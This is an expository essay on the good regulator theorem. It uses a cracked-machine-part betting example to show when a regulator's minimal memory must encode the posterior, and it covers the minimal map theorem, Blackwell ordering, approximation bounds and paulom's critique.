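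### One ticket at two prices

In the machine part example, the two readings give three posteriors, but with a single ticket price the regulator never had to distinguish all three. Now suppose the ticket will cost either 0.3 or 0.7, and the regulator learns the price only after it has lost access to the readings. As before, it should buy when the probability of a crack is above the price.

| Observation (X) | Probability | Posterior probability of a crack | Price 0.3 | Price 0.7 |
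|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.34 | 0.059 | refuse | refuse |
| 01 or 10 | 0.32 | 0.5 | buy | refuse |
| 11 | 0.34 | 0.941 | buy | buy |

If the price is always 0.3, the regulator only has to remember whether there was at least one 1. This memory has two values with probabilities 0.34 and 0.66, so its entropy is

−0.34 log₂ 0.34 − 0.66 log₂ 0.66 = 0.529 + 0.396 = 0.925 bits

If the price is always 0.7, the regulator only has to remember whether both readings were 1. The two cases have probabilities 0.66 and 0.34, so the entropy is again 0.925 bits.

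If either price is possible, the three rows of the table have three different strategies. The price of 0.3 separates 00 from the mixed readings, and the price of 0.7 separates the mixed readings from 11. The set of games is therefore rich, and the smallest memory that allows optimal play is the number of 1s:

−0.34 log₂ 0.34 − 0.32 log₂ 0.32 − 0.34 log₂ 0.34 = 0.529 + 0.526 + 0.529 = 1.584 bits

Storing X itself would mean keeping 01 and 10 apart, with probability 0.16 each:

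0.529 + 0.423 + 0.423 + 0.529 = 1.904 bits

The difference is 0.32 bits. The readings disagree with probability 0.32, and when they do, their order carries one bit of information that the minimal memory does not store.

Two memory values are not enough to achieve the best possible expected gain at both prices. At a price of 0.3, the best gain is 0.48 − 0.66 × 0.3 = 0.282, where 0.66 is the probability that at least one reading is 1, and 0.48 is the probability that this happens and the part is cracked. At a price of 0.7, the best gain is 0.32 − 0.34 × 0.7 = 0.082, where 0.34 is the probability that both readings are 1, and 0.32 is the probability that this happens and the part is cracked.

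Suppose the regulator remembers only whether there was at least one 1, and the price turns out to be 0.7. The probability of a crack given at least one 1 is 0.48/0.66 = 0.727, slightly above the price, so the regulator should buy. Its expected gain is 0.48 − 0.66 × 0.7 = 0.018, which is 0.064 less than the best possible gain. The whole loss comes from the mixed readings, which have probability 0.32. After a mixed reading, the regulator pays 0.7 for a ticket worth 0.5 on average, so the expected loss is 0.32 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.064.

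| What the regulator remembers | Entropy of the memory | Expected gain at price 0.3 | Expected gain at price 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of 1s | 1.584 bits | 0.282 | 0.082 |
| Whether there was at least one 1 | 0.925 bits | 0.282 | 0.018 |
| Whether both readings were 1 | 0.925 bits | 0.218 | 0.082 |
| The first reading only | 1 bit | 0.250 | 0.050 |

A regulator that remembers only the first reading loses 0.032 in each game, so its total loss is also 0.064. No memory with two values does better. If 00 and 11 share a value, the regulator cannot gain from the readings and loses 0.082 in each game. If they have different values, 01 must share a value with one of them, and so must 10. Each of these mergers adds a loss of 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032 in one of the two games. If the two prices are equally likely, the regulator can gain 0.182 on average with three memory values, but at most 0.150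 with two.

### How many games make a rich set

When the system has two states, a ticket separates two posteriors if its price lies between them. With k different posteriors, the regulator must therefore face at least k − 1 prices, one in each gap. The example has three posteriors, so it needs at least two prices.

Whether a set of games is rich also depends on the observations. Suppose the regulator gets a third test reading, also correct with probability 0.8. The probability of a crack is then 0.015, 0.2, 0.8 or 0.985, depending on whether zero, one, two or three readings are 1. The prices 0.3 and 0.7 both fall between 0.2 and 0.8, so they call for the same purchases, and the regulator can play both games optimally if it remembers only whether most of the readings were 1. The two games are therefore no longer sufficient, and separating all four posteriors would take prices such as 0.1,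 0.5 and 0.9.

For a system with more states, we can build a rich set by offering a separate ticket on each state. Two different posteriors must assign different probabilities to at least one state, and a ticket on that state at a price between the two probabilities separates them. If there are finitely many observations, a finite list of tickets is enough.

Once the set of games is rich, adding more does not increase the memory the regulator needs. Observations that give equal posteriors lead to the same strategy in any game that satisfies the set-up, so the regulator never has to distinguish them. In the example, a regulator facing a hundred prices instead of two would still need only 1.584 bits.

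### Comparing memories over all possible games

Statisticians had compared sources of information by their value for decisions long before Wentworth's post. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) traces the standard comparison to Blackwell's articles of 1951 and 1953. One source is Blackwell more informative than another if everybody who maximises expected utility does at least as well with the first as with the second, whatever decision they face. Equivalently, somebody could imitate the second source by merging or randomising the first source's values, without any further access to the state.

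For example, the number of 1s is more informative than the first reading. A regulator that has the number can report 0 if it is zero, 1 if it is two, and the result of a coin toss if it is one. For a cracked part, the report is 1 with probability 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, the same as for the first reading, and it is equally accurate for a sound part.

Many pairs of sources can't be ranked, because which one is better depends on the game. In the table of gains above, remembering whether there was at least one 1 is better than remembering the first reading when the price is 0.3, but worse when it is 0.7. Remembering the number of 1s is at least as good as either in every game, because it retains all the information the readings provide about S.

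Blackwell's comparison also suggests that richness is a reasonable condition. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* calls a rule for updating beliefs strictly Blackwell monotone if more information never makes the agent worse off and always makes it strictly better off in some decision problem. Bayes' law has this property, so if a regulator uses its memory according to Bayes' law, any loss of information about S will reduce its expected utility in some possible game. The set of all decision problems is rich, but Wentworth's condition requires much less, since two prices were enough for the machine part.

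### The minimal map theorem

Before he worked on regulators, Wentworth proved a related result, the minimal map theorem. Suppose a company photographs the streets of New York and uses the photographs to draw a map. The map leaves out almost everything in the photographs but keeps what people will need to answer their questions. Wentworth asked what the smallest map is that keeps everything relevant to a given question.

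The simplest case is a single true-or-false question q, such as whether Times Square is more than a mile from the Metropolitan Museum. The theorem's answer is the probability P(q|X), where X is the photographs. Like the two-stage theorem, this theorem has one part about keeping enough information and another about keeping no more than that.

The first part is that the probability P(q|X) keeps all the information in X about q, so that I(q; P(q|X)) = I(q; X). If we group together all the data sets after which the probability of "true" is 0.7, the probability of "true" for the group as a whole is also 0.7. Somebody who has lost the data but remembers the 0.7 should therefore still assign a probability of 0.7. They are as uncertain about q as somebody who has the data, so the mutual information is the same.

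This also holds for intermediate results. If a computer has processed the data far enough that it could finish calculating P(q|X) without the data, deleting them loses no information about q.

The second part is that no summary can keep all this information without determining the probability. Let g(X) be any summary. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that processing data cannot add information about q:

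I(q; X) ≥ I(q; g(X))

The two sides are equal only if X and q are independent given g(X), which means that X adds no information about q once g(X) is known. In that case P(q|g(X)) = P(q|X), so P(q|X) can be computed from g(X). Every summary that loses no information about q therefore contains at least as much information as P(q|X).

A regulator usually faces a system with more than two possible states. Wentworth's follow-up post, *How to Throw Away Information*, states the general version, in which the full probability distribution of a variable is a perfectly efficient map for any question about it. *Minimal Maps, Semi-Decisions, and Neural Representations*, which gives a short proof of the one-question case, also considers sets of properties of which exactly one holds. The states of a system form such a set. For the weather, the properties are that the day is cold, that it is mild and that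 it is hot, and their three probabilities make up the posterior.

In the example with the machine part, the two readings provide 0.461 bits of information about S, and so does the number of 1s, while "at least one 1" provides only 0.332. The number of 1s takes 1.584 bits to store, more than three times the information it provides about S. The minimal map is the smallest summary that loses nothing relevant, but most of its entropy can still be uncertainty about which posterior the data produced.

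One commenter objected to Wentworth's description of the probability as a summary of the data, because P(q|X) also depends on the prior, the probability of q before any data arrive. Wentworth accepted this. In the two-stage theorem, the prior has no effect on which observations share a memory value, as long as it gives every state a positive probability. By Bayes' rule, x and x′ have equal posteriors exactly when the ratio P(x|s)/P(x′|s) is the same for every state s, and this ratio doesn't depend on the prior. If only one part in ten were cracked, the posterior after either 01 or 10 would be 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the minimal memory would still merge them. But the prior affects which games are rich. With posteriors of 0.007, 0.1 and 0.64, the regulator would refuse the ticket at 0.7 whatever the readings were, so the two prices would no longer separate all three posteriors.

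### Whether the two-stage theorem is only a corollary

A critic on LessWrong argued that Wentworth's result about regulators is just an obvious corollary of the minimal map theorem. The criticism is partly right. Wentworth himself says in his post that a memory containing all the relevant information about S and as little else as possible is exactly what the minimal map theorem describes.

The minimal map theorem assumes that a summary loses no information about S, whereas the two-stage theorem has to derive this from the regulator's success in its games. The derivation fails for a single game, since a regulator that faces only the price of 0.3 plays perfectly with 0.332 of the 0.461 bits. It works with a second round of information because the regulator must then be ready for any game in a rich set. It cannot merge two different posteriors without losing expected utility, so its memory is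 a sufficient statistic. The critic is right that the minimal map theorem completes the proof from there.

The additional step is short, and Wentworth calls the end of the proof easy. It also has a precedent in Blackwell's work. If a memory is as good as the full data for every decision problem, it must contain all the information about the state that the data do. Wentworth's version replaces every decision problem with a set of games that may be small. It also requires the memory to be economical, so the memory must hold exactly the posterior and nothing more. Since most of the mathematics already existed, the theorem's main contribution is to identify circumstances in which an agent needs the whole posterior.

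The critic's second argument was that a regulator needs to model only the utility of outcomes, not the system. He gave the example of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Model-free versions can choose good actions by estimating how much reward to expect, without learning how the environment works. He concluded that predicting utility is the minimum a regulator needs to maximise it.

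For a single goal, predicted utility is a minimal summary for forecasting utility, but choosing the best output can require less memory. At a ticket price of 0.3, the expected profit from buying is −0.241 after 00, 0.2 after 01 or 10, and 0.641 after 11. Remembering these predictions takes three memory values, but two are enough for perfect play, because the regulator only has to know whether the expected profit is positive.

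With a rich set of games, modelling utility distinguishes exactly the same observations as storing the posterior. To be ready for every game, the critic's regulator would have to store the expected utility of each output in each game. These values determine the best output in every game, and this complete strategy determines the posterior. Conversely, the posterior is enough to calculate all the expected utilities.

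Because the memory requirement is derived from success, an observer who saw a regulator buy and refuse perfectly at both prices, after every pair of readings, could conclude that its memory has at least three values. The observer could not conclude that it has only three, because a regulator that also remembered the order of the readings would make the same purchases. Showing that the regulator stores no more than the posterior would require a limit on its memory or an examination of what it stores.

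## What each assumption contributes

If nothing limits the regulator's memory, M can equal X. In the machine-part example, the regulator would then distinguish 01 from 10 and store 1.904 bits instead of 1.584. It could compute the probability of a crack when it learns the price, or it could look up a purchase for each combination of readings and price without computing the probability. Forgetting never improves the decisions of a regulator that reasons by Bayes' law, so a regulator with unlimited memory has no reason to discard the order of the readings.

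Without a penalty on memory, half of the theorem still holds: different posteriors need different memory values, because the proof of this uses only optimal play and richness. Anyone who knows the regulator's code can therefore compute the posterior from M. *Sufficient Statistics* calls a statistic necessary if one can compute it from any sufficient statistic without the original data. Here M is sufficient and the posterior is necessary. But the readings X always determine the posterior, so one can also compute it from a tape that only records them. The theorem needs the penalty on memory to show that the regulator has processed its data.

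A cap on the number of memory values can replace the cost per bit. *Natural Abstraction*, a 2023 forum post that joins Wentworth's theorem to Blackwell's comparison of information sources, measures memory this way. If the observations lead to k different posteriors, k memory values are enough for every goal. With fewer than k, two observations with different posteriors must share a value, and the regulator does worse than it could on at least one possible goal. With exactly k values and a rich set of games, each posterior gets its own value, so M is again the posterior.

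### Two measures of memory cost

The proof measured memory by its entropy, H(M). Another natural measure is the mutual information I(X;M), the number of bits the memory carries about the observation. They are related by

I(X;M) = H(M) − H(M|X)

where H(M|X) is the entropy that remains in M for somebody who knows X. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, call this remainder the noise entropy. It is zero when the memory is a fixed function of the observation.

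Suppose the regulator stores the number of 1s together with the result of a coin toss. H(M) rises from 1.584 to 2.584 bits, but I(X;M) stays at 1.584 because the toss is independent of the readings. Minimising H(M) therefore removes the toss, whereas minimising I(X;M) does not. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) contains the general step. By the chain rule for mutual information, adding a variable that depends only on a summary does not change the summary's information about its target.

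The theorem needs only a small change under the second measure. Let T again be a label for the posterior. Optimal play makes T a function of M, so

I(X;M) = H(T) + I(X;M|T)

The smallest possible value is H(T), which M reaches when it carries no information about X beyond T. Two observations then lead to the same probability distribution over memory values exactly when they have the same posterior, so the memory contains only the posterior and random noise.

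The choice of measure matters more when the regulator has too little memory for perfect play. With prices of 0.3 and 0.7 equally likely, several two-valued memories achieve 0.150, the highest average gain possible for a memory of that size.

| What the regulator remembers | H(M) | I(X;M) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there was at least one 1 | 0.925 bits | 0.925 bits |
| The first reading | 1 bit | 1 bit |
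| 0 after 00, 1 after 11, a coin toss after 01 or 10 | 1 bit | 0.68 bits |

Of these, "at least one 1" has the lowest entropy and the coin toss has the lowest mutual information. Strouse and Schwab find the same contrast in data compression generally. Penalising entropy gives a deterministic rule for sorting the data, while penalising mutual information gives a probabilistic one. They associate mutual information with the resources needed for communication, and entropy with those needed for representation, which for human memory would be roughly the number of neurons or synapses. A regulator has to hold M until the game arrives, so H(M) is the better fit. However, a physical memory that picks up noise by itself can never reach the minimum H(T), so only the weaker conclusion applies to it.

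### When the regulator knows the game from the start

If Y arrives together with X, the regulator can choose its output immediately and store only that. At a price of 0.3 it buys with probability 0.66, and at 0.7 with probability 0.34. If the prices are equally likely, it buys half the time, so storing "buy" or "refuse" takes 1 bit instead of 1.584 bits.

The games are still rich, the play perfect and the memory minimal, but M is no longer the posterior, because "buy" can follow 11 at either price or a mixed reading at the low price. Even with a hundred possible prices, M would need at most 1 bit, since there are only two outputs. The one-stage theorem still applies to each game separately.

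The theorem requires the regulator to lose access to X before it learns the game. A long delay before acting is not a substitute, because a regulator that knows its game stores only its decision, even if it has to wait a year before it can buy.

### Too few games

With a poor set of games and no ties, M corresponds one to one with the optimal strategy. That strategy may be much coarser than the posterior, as with the single price of 0.3. *Natural Abstraction* shows more generally that a single goal never requires more memory values than there are distinct optimal outputs. With fewer values than that, adding one always increases the best achievable utility.

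The same post shows that a regulator with more memory may keep none of the information a smaller one would keep. For example, suppose a crate has one of three colours and one of four sizes, with all twelve combinations equally likely. The regulator sees the crate and later makes one guess, which scores 1 for the right colour or 1.2 for the right size. With three memory values, its best plan is to store the colour, which scores 1 every time. Storing three of the sizes would score 1.2 only three times in four, an average of 0.9. With four values, its best plan is to store the size, which scores 1.2 every time, and it then has no information about the colour.

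### Ties between optimal outputs

The richness condition in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* requires only that the optimal strategy "differs" in some game, which is too weak when outputs tie. With the ticket at exactly 0.5, each of the three posteriors has a different set of best outputs, but two memory values are enough for perfect play.

The regulator can group the mixed readings with 00 or with 11, and it stores 0.925 bits either way. The minimal memory is therefore not unique, and neither of these two memories is the posterior.

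Wentworth remarks that when there are ties, the requirement of minimal information takes over the role of uniqueness. This works for observations with equal posteriors, because storing different strategies for them would take extra information. It has the opposite effect on observations with different posteriors, because a minimal memory merges them whenever a tie allows it.

The fix is to require that, for any two different posteriors, some game has no output that is best for both, so no single strategy is optimal for both.

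If two posteriors share an optimal strategy, the regulator can give both the same memory value and every other posterior its own. It still plays optimally, and H(M) is less than H(T). The repaired condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for the theorem's conclusion, at least when H(M) is the cost.

Both readings of "differs" also appear in work on statistical approximation. In *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, Plummer (2026) asks how far one can distort a posterior without spoiling a given decision. He calls two posteriors equivalent for the decision if they have the same set of best actions, but an approximation is adequate if at least one of its best actions is acceptable under the true posterior. A regulator merging observations needs only the second, weaker property.

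### Games about the data themselves

The two-stage set-up assumes that the outcome of each game depends on S and never directly on X. Without this assumption, storing the posterior on the state of the part may not be enough. Suppose we add a third game to the two ticket prices, in which the regulator earns 1 if it correctly reports what the first sensor read. A regulator that stored only the number of 1s answers correctly after 00 and 11 but has to guess after a mixed reading, so it succeeds with probability 0.84. Perfect play in all three games requires storing all of X, which takes four memory values and 1.904 bits.

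The theorem holds again if S includes the first reading, so that the system state is a pair consisting of the part's condition and the first reading. The observations 01 and 10 then have different posteriors, because the regulator is certain that the first reading was 0 after 01 and 1 after 10. There are now four posteriors, and the theorem correctly requires 1.904 bits.

This repair is always available, but it needs care. If the games can depend on every detail of the data, S has to include all of X, the posterior becomes a complete record, and the theorem only shows that the regulator must keep everything. *Natural Abstraction* starts with this case, where payoffs depend directly on what the agent observed, and a memory is at least as good as every other for all goals only if it keeps all the distinctions. The regulator can safely discard data when the payoff depends on a system S rather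 than directly on the observation, and it can discard more when the games depend on less of S.

### Later evidence about the system

The later information Y may also be evidence about S. After both rounds, Bayes' rule gives

P(s|x, y) = P(s|x) · P(y|s, x) / Σ P(s′|x) · P(y|s′, x), summed over s′

If Y is independent of X given S, then P(y|s, x) = P(y|s). The observation x enters the update only through P(s|x), so a regulator that stored this posterior can complete the update without X. Its best output in each game is a function of the stored posterior and y, and the rest of the proof still holds.

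Later evidence can also make a poor set of games rich. Suppose the ticket always costs 0.3, but the regulator receives a third test reading, correct with probability 0.8, after it loses access to the first two.

| First two readings | Crack probability if the third is 0 | Crack probability if the third is 1 | Best strategy at price 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.015 | 0.2 | never buy |
| 01 or 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | buy if the third reading is 1 |
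| 11 | 0.8 | 0.985 | always buy |

Each of the three posteriors requires a different strategy, so the regulator needs the full 1.584 bits even though its goal never changes. Without the third reading, 0.925 bits were enough. So the "games" in the theorem don't have to be different goals. A regulator with a single fixed goal may have to keep the whole posterior if it will later combine what it remembers with new data.

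A message that the first reading was correct breaks the independence condition. As with the question about the first sensor, including the sensor's error in S makes Y independent of X again, given the enlarged state.

### Play that is nearly optimal

A tie at a price of exactly 0.5 seems accidental, and a price of 0.51 removes it. With possible prices of 0.3 and 0.51, the games are rich and the theorem requires 1.584 bits. But a regulator that remembers only whether there was at least one 1 loses nothing at 0.3. At 0.51 it overpays by 0.01 after a mixed reading, which has probability 0.32, so its expected loss is 0.0032. That is about 2% of the best possible gain at that price, and the regulator saves 0.66 bits, more than 40% of the memory the theorem requires. The theorem's memory requirement therefore depends heavily on the assumption of perfect optimality.

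A general bound shows when such savings are safe. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which *On the error probability of stochastic decision and stochastic decoding* (2017) defines as half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. This equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of states. The distance between the posteriors after 00 and after a mixed reading is 0.5 − 0.059 = 0.441.

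Let B be the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoff, and let d be the total variation distance between the posteriors after x and x′. For any strategy σ, let W(σ, x) be its expected payoff after x, averaged over the games. Suppose σ is best after x and σ′ is best after x′, and the regulator merges the two observations by playing σ′ after both. Its loss after x splits into three parts:

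W(σ, x) − W(σ′, x) = [W(σ, x) − W(σ, x′)] + [W(σ, x′) − W(σ′, x′)] + [W(σ′, x′) − W(σ′, x)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because σ′ is best after x′. Each of the other two compares the same strategy under two posteriors. Changing one posterior into the other moves a total probability of d between states, and this changes the average payoff by at most B·d. The loss after x is therefore at most 2·B·d. The regulator suffers it only when x occurs, so

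expected loss ≤ 2 · B · d · P(x)

The regulator may choose which strategy to replace, so P(x) can be the smaller of the two probabilities. This relies mainly on a standard result in decision theory. When utilities are bounded by 1, a decision based on a distribution within ε of the right one is at most 2ε worse than a decision based on the right one (Jewson, Smith and Holmes, 2018, *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*).

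The factor of 2 cannot be reduced in general. Suppose the regulator earns 1 for correctly guessing whether the part is cracked. After a mixed reading, "sound" is one of two equally good guesses. If the regulator also guesses "sound" after 11, it loses 0.941 − 0.059 = 0.882, which is exactly 2 × 0.441. The bound is usually loose. In the game with prices of 0.3 and 0.7, a regulator that plays the strategy for 11 after the mixed readings loses 0.032 on average, while the bound is 2 × 0.441 × 0.32 = 0.282.

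The regulator can save more memory when it has more data. Suppose it has ten readings, each correct with probability 0.8. The number of 1s can take eleven values, each with its own posterior, and storing it takes 3.27 bits. But the probability of a crack is 0.996 after seven 1s and 0.9998 after eight, so the regulator loses little by merging seven to ten 1s into one memory value and zero to three into another. This leaves five values, which take 1.59 bits, about half as much. Suppose the regulator uses the strategy for eight 1s in the first group and the strategy for two 1s in the second. Applying the bound to each merged observation then gives a total loss of at most 0.0017 for any set of games that satisfies the set-up, when payoffs differ by at most 1.

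Suppose the posteriors after observations x and x′ give some set of states probabilities that differ by d, and the regulator is offered a ticket that pays 1 if the state is in that set, at a price halfway between the two probabilities. The regulator should buy the ticket after one observation and refuse it after the other. If it has merged the two observations, it loses d/2 after at least one of them, so its expected loss is at least d/2 times the smaller of P(x) and P(x′). For 00 and the mixed readings, the halfway price is 0.28 and the loss is at least 0.07. A regulator with small losses on all such tickets can therefore merge two observations only if their posteriors are close or one of the observations is rare. Approximately optimal play thus implies an approximate posterior if the games include enough tickets. Later theorems about agents with many goals have similar error bounds.

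For a single game, the effect of a tolerance ε depends heavily on the payoffs. Under squared error, Plummer shows that the acceptable outputs are those within √ε of the posterior mean. With a tolerance of 0.05, the number 0.28 is acceptable both after 00 and after a mixed reading, so two memory values are enough where exact play needed three. In a yes-or-no guess, choosing the less likely answer lowers the expected score by |2p − 1|, where p is the probability of "yes". A tolerance below that amount changes nothing, and a tolerance at or above it makes both answers acceptable.

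### Systems with very many states

For a machine with 100 parts, each either sound or cracked, the posterior is a distribution over 2¹⁰⁰ states. A regulator can store a label for the posterior instead of all those probabilities. Because the posterior is a function of the observation, the label takes no more memory than the observation itself (H(T) ≤ H(X)).

Under the exact theorem, the regulator may have to store all of its data. If a sensor reports eight decimal places, for example, even the last digit may shift the posterior slightly, and a rich set of games then forces the regulator to keep every digit. For large systems, most of the compression one would expect from a model has to come from accepting small losses.

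Total variation is a strict measure of how much information such a regulator can discard. Suppose one observation gives each of the 100 parts a crack probability of 0.5 and another gives each 0.6, with the parts independent. No single part's probability differs by more than 0.1, but the total variation distance between the two joint distributions is nearly 0.7. For a thousand parts it is above 0.99. The bound on the loss from merging the two observations is then larger than the range of payoffs, which makes it uninformative.

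If each game concerns only one part, however, the regulator can apply the bound to that part's probability alone, with d = 0.1, so the loss after the merged observation is at most a fifth of the payoff range. Such a set of games isn't rich. If two posteriors give every part the same crack probability but differ in whether the parts tend to crack together, each game has the same optimal play under both. A regulator that faces only these games needs at most 100 probabilities from the joint distribution.

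Engineers who design controllers for partly visible systems deliberately accept losses of this kind. *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMDPs with Continuous Spaces* (2024) describes the posterior as the most common summary of a controller's history, but concentrates on lossy summaries with provable error bounds. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) studies a controller that uses only a recent window of measurements and controls. Its analysis replaces the full range of posteriors with a finite set, those the window could produce from a fixed starting distribution. The expected error of this replacement limits the controller's loss, and it depends on how fast the influence of the initial distribution fades as new measurements arrive. If that influence fades quickly, a controller that stores a few recent readings rather than a posterior can perform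 close to optimally.

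## Whether the memory holds probabilities or only sorts observations

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* proves that two observations share a memory value exactly when they have the same posterior. This is narrower than its closing claim that the memory M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior". In the machine-part example, the three memory values could be 0, 1 and 2 or three colours of ink, and the probability 0.059 need not appear in any of them.

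The LessWrong author paulom objected, in a 2023 forum post and in a comment on Wentworth's own post, that M only groups observations. Many different systems lead to the same grouping, so nobody can recover the posterior from M alone. On paulom's account, the whole regulator encodes the posterior, meaning M together with the strategies that turn memory values into outputs.

### Two sensors and one set of bets

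Suppose two workshops test the same kind of part, which is cracked half of the time. Each workshop takes two readings with independent errors. A reading is correct with probability 0.8 in one workshop and 0.75 in the other. As before, the regulator learns the price of its ticket only after it has lost access to the readings.

| Observation (X) | Posterior at accuracy 0.8 | Posterior at accuracy 0.75 | Price 0.3 | Price 0.7 | Price 0.08 |
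|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.059 | 0.1 | refuse | refuse | refuse at 0.8, buy at 0.75 |
| 01 or 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | buy | refuse | buy |
| 11 | 0.941 | 0.9 | buy | buy | buy |

If the price is always 0.3 or 0.7, the best regulators in the two workshops have the same three memory values and make the same purchases, so a regulator built for one workshop is also optimal in the other. The best purchases differ at a price of 0.08, because it lies between the two workshops' posteriors after 00. At that price, a regulator built for the more accurate tests would refuse a ticket worth 0.1 in the other workshop after 00, and would lose 0.006 on average.

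An observer can infer even less from M alone. If each reading were correct with probability only 0.2, the posterior would be 0.941 after 00 and 0.059 after 11. M would group the readings the same way, but the regulator would reverse its purchases. An observer who saw only this grouping could not tell whether 11 is evidence for or against a crack.

Counting how often each memory value occurs would help a little, since the two readings disagree 32% of the time at accuracy 0.8 and 37.5% of the time at 0.75. But working out the accuracy from these frequencies requires assuming that the errors are independent and the two readings equally reliable, and M does not contain that information.

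### How finely the bets fix the probabilities

The argument that the whole regulator encodes the posterior assumes that the regulator can play every game whose payoff depends on its output and S. Each memory value m has a probability distribution P(S|m) over the system's states. If this distribution were different, the best output would change in some game, so the outputs across all games determine the distribution.

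This information does not have to pass from the observation through M. A designer could work out the best purchases once and build them into the regulator. The two-stage theorem does not count this information, because H(M) measures only the memory of the observation and the theorem puts no limit on the strategies.

With fewer games, the bets only give ranges for the probabilities. At prices of 0.3 and 0.7, a perfect regulator's purchases show that the posterior is at most 0.3 after 00, between 0.3 and 0.7 after a mixed reading, and at least 0.7 after 11. An observer who also knows that half of all parts are cracked, and that the two readings are independent and equally accurate, can conclude that the accuracy is at least 0.604. If a price of 0.08 were added, refusing to buy after 00 would show that the accuracy is at least 0.772, and buying would show that it is between 0.604 and 0.772.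 With a price at every hundredth, the observer could locate each posterior to within 0.01, though the regulator would still need only three memory values.

A set of games can therefore be rich, as the two-stage theorem requires, and still leave the probabilities very uncertain. For a system whose observations lead to k different posteriors, paulom gives k² as a loose upper bound on the number of games a rich set needs. By contrast, a set that is rich for every possible system must contain games arbitrarily close to any given game. With tickets on a crack, this means every interval between 0 and 1 contains a price, so a regulator that bets perfectly at all of those prices reveals its posteriors exactly.

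Even then, the observer has to know what the payoffs are worth to the regulator. Suppose the tests have accuracy 0.8, but money is worth 16/9 times as much to the regulator when the part is cracked, perhaps because its owner then has to pay for a repair. After 00, the odds of a crack are 1 to 16, and weighting them by the value of money gives 1 to 9. The regulator buys at any price below 0.1, as if it had the less accurate tests. At prices of 0.08, 0.3 and 0.7, it makes the same purchases as the best regulator in the other workshop.

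More prices would break this particular match, since the regulator now buys after a mixed reading at any price up to 0.64. But no number of prices would distinguish it from a regulator that values money equally in both states and started with a crack probability of 0.64 instead of 0.5. The claim that outputs determine the posterior takes the utility function as given, as does Wentworth's set-up.

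### What Wentworth's wording can mean

Wentworth's sentence is defensible if "store" means that the memory value identifies the posterior. M and the posterior sort observations into the same groups, so their values correspond one-to-one. In the first workshop, for example, the memory value for two 1s corresponds to a posterior of 0.941.

Anyone who knows the prior and the accuracy of the tests can write this dictionary using Bayes' rule. Wentworth's set-up takes both as fixed, so M determines the posterior for a reader who knows the whole set-up. Someone who examined the memory without knowing the prior and the accuracy of the tests would not find probabilities there.

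The dictionary also differs between systems while M stays the same, which is why paulom insists on the distinction. But paulom accepts the remaining claim, that a regulator able to play every game must, as a whole, model the posterior.

### An order on memories

The two-stage theorem identifies the best memory. The same 2023 post also discusses the more general question of when one memory is at least as good as another for every goal that depends only on S. For goals that depend on the observation X itself, the answer is Blackwell's comparison, in which the better memory can be used to simulate the other.

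If the goals depend only on S, what matters about a memory is how its values relate to the states. Any rule for what to remember, P(m|x), induces a map from states to memory values:

P(m|s) = Σ P(x|s) P(m|x), summed over x

The induced map is the probability that the regulator ends up with memory value m when the system is in state s. The post gives its formula for equally likely observations. For the tests with accuracy 0.8, some memories with values 0 and 1 have these induced maps.

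| What the regulator remembers | P(1) if the part is sound | P(1) if the part is cracked |
|---|---|---|
| The first reading | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The second reading | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 after 00, 1 after 11, a coin toss after 01 or 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Whether there was at least one 1 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Whether both readings were 1 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

For two memories M and M′, the following conditions are equivalent:

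1. Some rule γ, which may be random, turns values of M into values of M′ so that P(m′|s) = Σ γ(m′|m) P(m|s), summed over m, for every state s.
2. For any set of outputs, a regulator with M can produce every table of probabilities P(r|s) that a regulator with M′ can produce.
3. For any set of outputs and any utility function that depends only on the state and the output, the best expected utility with M is at least as high as with M′.

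When they hold, M is at least as high as M′ in paulom's order. The proof follows the proof of Blackwell's theorem.

**From 1 to 2.** A regulator with M applies γ to its memory value and then follows whatever policy a regulator with M′ would follow.

**Condition 2 implies condition 1.** Let the possible outputs be the values of M′. A regulator with M′ can output its memory value, so by condition 2 a regulator with M can produce the same table. The policy it uses is γ.

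**From 2 to 3.** Expected utility depends only on P(s) and the table P(r|s). The regulator with M can choose from at least as many tables, so its best expected utility is at least as high.

To show that condition 3 implies condition 2, suppose a regulator with M′ can produce a table t′ that a regulator with M cannot. The tables available with M form a closed, bounded set, which is convex because the regulator can randomise between policies. The hyperplane separation theorem then gives weights w(s, r) for which t′ has a higher weighted total than any table in that set. Expected utility multiplies each state's contribution by P(s), so M′ is strictly better for the utility function u(s, r) = w(s, r)/P(s), which contradicts condition 3.

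The prior does not appear in condition 1, so it does not affect the order as long as every state is possible.

The first three memories in the table have the same induced map, so they are equally good for every goal that depends only on S. They can still differ in how useful they are for a goal about the data. The first reading carries more information about X than the coin-toss memory does, so I(X;M) does not measure how useful a memory is for decisions about S.

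The three induced maps give the first reading, whether at least one reading was 1, and whether both were 1. None of them is above or below another in the ordering, so no rule can turn one into another.

### The top of the order

A memory with a separate value for each posterior lets a regulator do as well in every game about S as it would with the observation itself, so no memory can be higher in the order. For the machine part, this memory is the number of 1s.

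The number of 1s shares the top of the ordering with other memories. The complete pair of readings ranks equally high, because somebody who knew only that there was one 1 could toss a coin to choose between 01 and 10 and reproduce the right probabilities for each state. The number of 1s together with an irrelevant coin toss also ranks at the top. The two-stage theorem picks out the smallest of these top memories, and paulom proves that any memory with fewer values than there are posteriors ranks strictly lower.

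The proof constructs a game. If the memory has too few values, some value must sometimes follow each of two observations, x₁ and x₂, that have different posteriors. These posteriors are lists of probabilities, p₁ and p₂, with one entry per state. The first output's payoffs in each state are the entries of p₁ divided by the length of p₁, which is the square root of the sum of its squares. The second output's payoffs are computed from p₂ in the same way. After x₁, the first output's expected payoff is the length of p₁, and the second output's is smaller because the posteriors differ. After x₂, the second output is better for the same reason.

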